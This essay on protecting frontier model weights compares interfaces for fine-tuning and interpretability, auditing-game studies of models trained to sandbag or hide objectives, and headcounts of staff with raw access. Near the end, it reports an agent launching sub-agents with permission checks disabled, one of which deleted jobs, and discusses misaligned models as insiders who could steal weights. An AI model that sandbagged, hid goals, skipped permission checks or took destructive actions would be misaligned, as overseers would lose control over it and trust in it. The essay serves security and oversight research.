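Operations that an interface's designers did not plan for are harder to support. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, evens out the strength of the update to a whole table of weights in different directions before applying it. Tinker's `optim_step` lets a researcher choose the learning rate, but it doesn't let her insert an operation like this between the gradient and the update. To do this on her own machine, she would have to download a gradient as large as the table at every training step.

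The developer could add the Muon optimiser to the service, but that wouldn't help a researcher who invents a new one. Giving researchers smaller building blocks to combine would help more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how NNsight's users can already write their own attention mechanisms. But blocks that flexible would be as hard to approve as the general-purpose tools considered for the SL5 enclaves.

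Performance engineers have a similar problem at a lower level. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, speeds up a model by dividing the attention calculation into blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. No existing function could do this, so it required new code for the chip itself. Engineers may also need so much control over a machine that they could switch off an output limit enforced by its software. The limit would then have to be enforced by hardware, like the one RAND recommends at SL4.

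This work seldom needs the real weights. Multiplying by a table of random numbers takes about as long as multiplying by a table of learned ones, so engineers can do most of their tests on a dummy model of the same shape. Exceptions include mixture-of-experts models, where the learned weights determine which parts process each token and therefore how evenly the work is spread across the chips. Engineers also need the real model at the end to check that the faster code gives the right answers.

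### Auditing games

How much these gaps matter depends on what deeper access would reveal. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with a model it had secretly trained to please the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found this objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that sparse autoencoders were among the techniques used.

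The game is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but the number of winning teams doesn't show how much any one kind of access contributed. A team that can search the training data may find the objective there without looking inside the model, so a fair test of access to activations has to give the data to every team or to none. Such a game is also hard to repeat, since the players know the answer afterwards.

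The UK AI Security Institute gave one team more access partway through an auditing game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the game's five models deliberately did badly on certain tests (*sandbagging*), and the other three were harmless decoys with odd habits. In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations. They judged only one model correctly, flagging all three decoys and missing one of the sandbaggers.

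In the second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. They now judged two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger to full performance, but training sometimes improved the decoys too, so the auditors couldn't be sure whether an improvement was a sign of sandbagging.

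This is weak evidence about access, because there was only one team of auditors and they spent extra time on models they had already studied. But it is encouraging for a mediated interface, because the most useful tool was fine-tuning on a handful of examples, which a service like Tinker already offers. A probe also correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, though probes gave false alarms on the decoys.

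### Do internals tell an auditor more than answers?

Automated benchmarks avoid some of these problems by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

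With only an ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none of them used the model's internals. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish a reply from its opening words. A second AI model wrote many different prompts for each technique.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have.

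The comparison isn't quite fair to the tools that use internals, because only the text-based techniques had a second model to generate prompts. Without one, those techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The best tool may also have given indirect access to training data. It did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because a model that continues raw text tends to reproduce what it was trained on. Haiku 4.5 is also much less capable than today's agents, which might make better use of a confusing tool.

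In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool reads inside a model from what anyone could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a request only if logging was off and the risk was high. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned a false explanation, and some learned none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

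| Information given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients of the inputs | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Best gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

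Asking a truthful model worked better than any tool. When a model gave a false explanation or none, gradients helped a little, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients reflected which facts affected the decision, while most other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

The simpler gradient method, one of the few tools that helped, needs only the gradients with respect to a model's inputs. RAND's proposed backpropagation function returns those gradients, so the method would work through one of the oldest designs for a mediated interface.

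Reading internals should still help in some cases. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has information about the user's gender but refuses to reveal it. In an example the researchers chose for clarity, activations in the model's middle layers strongly indicated the answer. Reading what information a model has may be easier than working out why it does something.

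These benchmarks do not show that access to internals is useless. They tested particular tools, mostly on small models with artificial flaws, and a much better tool could produce better results. The need to develop such a tool is a reason to give interpretability researchers a good interface, even while the measured benefits are small. It is a weaker reason to give all of them raw access.

### Practising on another model

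A researcher can often avoid the limits of an interface by developing her method on a model that doesn't need protecting. Suppose she wants to find the parts of a secret model that produce flattery, using Bushnaq and colleagues' method:

1. She develops the code on a small open model, with raw access to its weights.
2. She tests it on larger open models and on weaker models from her own company.
3. Reviewers check the finished code.
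4. The code runs on the secret model, and only a short description of the results comes out.

Most bugs don't depend on which model a researcher uses, so the first two steps can save her a lot of time on the protected model. The substitutes have also become much better, now that anyone with enough computing power can study K3.

Substitutes don't help if the behaviour exists only in the protected model, as some of the researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed had found. The method may also be hard to scale up. K3 is about 40,000 times as large as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, and they had to balance five training goals to get a good result. Anyone scaling it up would probably have to adjust that balance several times on the protected model, so the "final experiment" would be a series of experiments.

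Results can fail to carry over even between models of the same size. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their test models, all of which had the weaker training against confessing. The tools that used model internals did worse than ordinary chat on models with the stronger training, although both groups came from the same version of Llama.

Szablewski and colleagues studied this more systematically by training 61 models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted most of the models to show their quirk about equally often. How easily a tool found the quirk still depended strongly on the training method, the quirk and the model's architecture. Quirks were often harder to find when the data that taught them was part of the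 model's normal training instead of a separate fine-tune at the end.

Most test models have artificial flaws added at the end of training, but developers mainly worry about flaws that arose by themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on natural behaviour. In one case, an open model from Google wrongly described what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

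An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would affect a model's behaviour. All three tools had helped auditors find artificial flaws in earlier work, but here none improved on simply reading the conversation, even after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better settings. Their output often mentioned both the behaviour and its cause, but rarely connected the two.

Karvonen and colleagues' test has its own limits. They let tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come too close to running the experiment and seeing the answer. The models also weren't trying to hide anything. Even so, a tool's success on artificial flaws is a poor guide to how it will do on natural ones.

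A developer could reduce the risk by testing the method on the protected model before relying on it. Through the fine-tuning service, the researcher could give one copy of the model a harmless quirk and train another on the same prompts with normal answers. The method should find the quirk in the first copy and nothing in the second. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls like the second copy, and two of their apparent detections turned out to be reactions to the training data.

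Passing this test would not prove that the method can find flattery that arose naturally. Failing it would be more informative, because the researcher would know not to trust the method when it finds no hidden flattery. She would then have to find out what went wrong inside the protected model, which she can't freely inspect, and her substitutes may not have the same problem.

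## How many people still need raw access

Even if every researcher worked through an interface, someone would still have to maintain the machines that hold the weights. No developer seems to have published how many people can read its weights now, or how many would still need to. The available figures are recommendations, opinions and informed guesses, and they count different groups.

### Recommended numbers

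At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code under an output limit, 50 work in an isolated room and 20 copy the weights. The first group doesn't have raw access, because the limit lets little leave the machine. The 50 have raw access inside the room, but only the 20 should be able to take a copy elsewhere. RAND doesn't say whether one person may belong to several groups, so its caps allow between 100 and 170 people in total.

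These caps are rules of thumb. RAND gives no calculation for them and sets the same ones for a company of 300 people as for one of 5,000. They also seem inconsistent with RAND's example of a monthly output quota, which suggests a hard limit of 50 accounts on the interface that RAND opens to 100 people. Perhaps the other 50 would share a slow connection, or perhaps RAND didn't mean the example to match the cap.

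Some of RAND's experts wanted to sharply cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They may disagree partly about what counts as access. RAND's figure of 20 copiers is already in the low tens, but its figure of 170 possible users is far higher. An expert who pictures researchers losing all contact with the weights will find the cut harder to accept than one who pictures them moving to a good interface.

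### Estimates of current practice

The closest thing to a count comes from Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's study. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. He named no company, but his team had recently interviewed senior staff at several of them. He thought the number was far too high, but accepted that hundreds of people needed some access to do their jobs. He therefore wanted companies to change the kind of access most of these people have and let fewer of them read the weights.

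In October 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's post about Tinker, estimated that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do it with scripts on machines that can read the weights. He called this an informed guess and cited no survey. Thinking Machines has since described Tinker as the kind of interface that leading companies use internally, so the true share may be lower.

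Shlegeris also argued that moving to an interface would be a big win even if 10% of a company's researchers kept direct access. The 10% is a hypothetical figure and covers all researchers, not only those who fine-tune. He was considering only models more capable than those available when he wrote, so researchers could keep raw access to older ones.

Guesses in the dispute over Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" ranged from 50 to 3,000 people, depending on how one reads the definition. An Anthropic employee, commenting under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, replied that most of the people the definition covers work at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners have authorised access to the weights. He gave no figure for either group.

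The most recent developer statement, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It is also the vaguest about numbers, and doesn't say how many accounts had this access before or how many still do. A count of standing accounts would also exclude everyone who can request temporary access, and that group could stay the same size even if the number of standing accounts fell to zero.

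*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers give regulators detailed evidence about their insider defences in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit it. Regulators could at least get a headcount this way, preferably with separate figures for standing access, access on request and access used during the year.

### Who remains

Nevo lists model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers as the people who need access. Once good interfaces exist, most model developers and interpretability researchers could probably use those instead. Judging by how the interfaces work, the roles below are most likely to keep raw access.

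| Role | Why an interface isn't enough | How to keep the group small |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build and run the interface | Their code handles the weights, and they have to repair it | Require two people to approve each change |
| Engineers on large training runs | They have to find out why a run failed and which checkpoint is sound | Automate restarts and routine checks |
| Inference engineers | Faster code needs a final test on the real model | Use random weights for earlier tests |
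| Staff who set up data centres | They have to move full copies | Give them encrypted copies that they can't open |
| Some interpretability researchers | Their methods take the weight tables apart | Develop methods on other models, then use an isolated room |
| System administrators and security investigators | They control the machines or examine them after a break-in | Divide duties so that nobody controls everything |
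| Emergency responders | They can't always wait for normal approval | Grant permission for a few hours and review it afterwards |

Interpretability researchers have the most doubtful need for raw access. Nevo notes that people disagree about whether any interpretability work requires free access to large parts of the weights, and he would have the researchers who do need it work in the isolated room. Raw access is hardest to take away from the people who run the interface, because fixing it quickly matters more as more researchers depend on it.

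Emergencies are especially hard for a small team. RAND suggests a 24-hour review for interface changes at SL4, which is a long time if the model's customers have lost service. At SL5, RAND accepts such outages and would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. A developer that won't accept such outages needs people who can step in at any hour.

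A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. If three of the roles in the table needed round-the-clock cover, they would fill 15 of RAND's 20 places for people who can copy the weights. Having engineers on call from home would take fewer people, but they would need a way to reach the weights from outside the office.

### A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers

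Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff, 600 of whom fine-tune models. Both figures are invented. If Shlegeris's guess holds here, 540 of those 600 now run scripts on machines that hold weights, and some of the 400 who don't fine-tune may have raw access for other reasons. The table compares this estimate with his 10% figure and with RAND's caps, assuming that RAND's three groups don't overlap and consist entirely of research staff.

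| Access | Now | 10% keep raw access | RAND's SL3 caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could take a copy away | 540 or more | 100 | 20 |
| Read weights only in an isolated room | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Run their own code under an output limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Use reviewed functions, or have no access | Up to 460 | 900 | 830 |

Shlegeris's version cuts the number of people who could steal the weights by about 80%, and RAND's version cuts it by 96%. RAND's version does this partly by giving another 150 people a safer way to run their own code.

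Those 150 places might still be too few. If 250 of the company's researchers worked on interpretability, optimisers or new architectures, 100 of them would have to use reviewed functions or other models instead. The company could rotate the places, since RAND wants all permissions to expire unless someone renews them. With four-month permissions, 150 places would serve 450 people a year. But a spy looking for someone to bribe would then have 450 people to choose from over the year, each with less time to steal anything.

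### Does a smaller group mean less risk?

Nevo uses a short calculation to argue for deep cuts in the number of people with access. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access and is 98% sure that each one wouldn't steal the weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them would is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. There is then about a 64% chance that at least one would, even in a group that most companies would consider small and trustworthy.

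The same formula works for other numbers. The third column below gives the chance that the group contains at least two thieves, which matters if copying the weights takes two people.

| People with access | At least one thief (98% sure of each) | At least two thieves (98% sure) | At least one thief (99.9% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% | 10% |
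| 540 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 42% |

Reducing the number of people with raw access always lowers the risk, but other changes sometimes lower it more. Fifty people who each need an accomplice to steal the weights are a smaller risk than 20 who can act alone, and 100 people whom the company has good reason to trust are a smaller risk than either. The table also leaves out the difficulty two thieves would have in finding each other.

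A 2% chance per person is probably too high. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that up to 4 million people in the United States had top-secret or higher clearance. He was surprised that there hadn't been dozens more like Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. If 2% of those people had been willing to leak, there would have been up to 80,000. However, most of them had never held anything worth billions of dollars, and successful spies go undetected. Schneier still thought the best defence was to need fewer trusted people.

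The formula also treats everyone with access as equally dangerous, but the people who remain after a cut tend to be the most powerful. A researcher with raw access can copy a model. An engineer who runs the interface might also raise the output limit, alter the logs or give somebody else an account, and could still do so after 500 researchers lost their raw access.

### What happened at the NSA

The NSA tried to shrink such a group. Snowden had been one of its roughly 1,000 system administrators. According to The Fiscal Times, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that he was cutting their number by about 90% and automating much of their work. Schneier objected in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, on Schneier on Security, that computer systems need trusted people to run them and that an agency of that size would always need thousands of them.

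A 2016 audit by the US Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had not reduced its number of *privileged users*, the people with more power over its systems than ordinary work requires. Before the leak, the agency hadn't known how many it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. The agency took privileges away from some users, made them apply again, and reported this as a reduction. The number then rose steadily until at least May 2016.

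Much the same happened with staff who could move data onto removable media, the closest counterpart to RAND's 20 copiers. The NSA kept its list of these staff manually, and the list became corrupted in the months before the breach. In early 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted the privilege to apply. It received fewer requests than its own unsupported estimate and declared the reduction complete, but the number of staff with the privilege grew over the next year.

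The audit also found that the NSA had introduced tiers of access that matched people's tasks, and the agency's managers pointed out that they had improved security while its work changed daily. Changing work also causes exceptions to build up, because each new project has a good reason to add one more person and nobody has an equally pressing reason to remove one. The software would have to enforce a cap like RAND's as a hard limit, so that adding a twenty-first person meant removing somebody else.

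The NSA's experience is also a reason to be careful when a claimed reduction comes without numbers. Anthropic may well have cut its standing accounts substantially, but outsiders can't tell whether the number has stayed down.

### Stolen accounts and concentrated checks

An intruder with a trusted employee's account can do whatever the employee can, so the loyalty of the remaining 20 people isn't enough to protect the weights. A smaller group gives the intruder fewer accounts to try, but also a clearer list of targets.

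Developers can make those accounts harder to use. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes several such controls. Only devices that the company manages can log in to systems containing weights, privileged cloud accounts require reauthentication every hour, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. Without an output limit, a thief could still move 450 gigabytes in an hour at one gigabit per second, which is more than a quarter of the total size of the files of Moonshot AI's K3.

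The best argument for a small group is that a developer can check its members properly. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The hypothetical company would need 1,080 screenings a year for 540 people, but only 40 for 20 people. If a security analyst spent an hour a week reviewing each person's activity, 540 people would require about 14 full-time analysts, and 20 people would require half of one analyst's time. RAND also recommends personal protection for people who handle sensitive material at SL5, which would hardly be practical for hundreds of people.

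However, Gekker and colleagues warn that ordinary background checks may not stop infiltrators who work for a state. They describe people who got remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, sometimes using "laptop farms" to reach company systems. Colleagues don't catch everyone either. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on convicted employees who stole data. People had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of these cases, but apparently not in the rest.

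So checks concentrated on these 20 people work best alongside controls that don't depend on trusting them, such as an output limit that none of them can change alone. These checks also don't stop a thief who gets in through a flaw in the server's software, without an employee's account.

### AI agents as users

RAND's caps limit the number of people with access, but AI agents now do some of the work that requires it. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for. Shlegeris's argument for interfaces covers both people and agents.

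The number of people in this group is a poor guide to how much data they could take out. The researcher who studies flattery takes up one of RAND's 100 places, but she might run 50 agents at once. If each agent had its own monthly quota, she could take out as much data as 50 researchers. A developer should therefore give her a single quota to share with all her agents.

RAND also based its quotas partly on how fast people read. Agents read much faster and could use far more data, so researchers would have a reason to ask for higher limits. It would be better to run the agents inside the protected network and let out only their reports. The agents could call reviewed functions as often as needed, and waiting a day for someone to approve new code would be less of a problem for them than for a person.

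Nevo's formula doesn't work for agents, because copies of one model are not independent. If one copy would steal the weights in a certain situation, the others probably would too. Fifty copies may be hardly riskier than one, or all 50 may fail together. For the same reason, a rule that two users must approve any copying of the weights gives little protection if both users are copies of the same model, so at least one of them should be a person.

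*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which deals with government agencies, argues that the danger from a misaligned model can be indistinguishable in practice from that of a disloyal employee, and that insider-risk programmes have yet to adapt. Some of their methods don't transfer to models, which have no debts or foreign relatives to investigate. But a developer can test a model thousands of times before giving it an account, though the tests are reliable only to the extent that the model can't recognise them.

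The agent may also run on the model that needs protection. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a model it didn't plan to release externally. If a company uses such a model for research, its agents could work on systems that hold their own weights.

An incident at Anthropic shows how easily agents can escape oversight. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs.

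Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Nothing in this account suggests that the agents touched any weights. But an agent with raw access and no log could have copied a model without deleting anything, and the company might not have noticed. If agents can reach the weights only through a server that logs every request, the server will keep a record regardless of the employee's settings.
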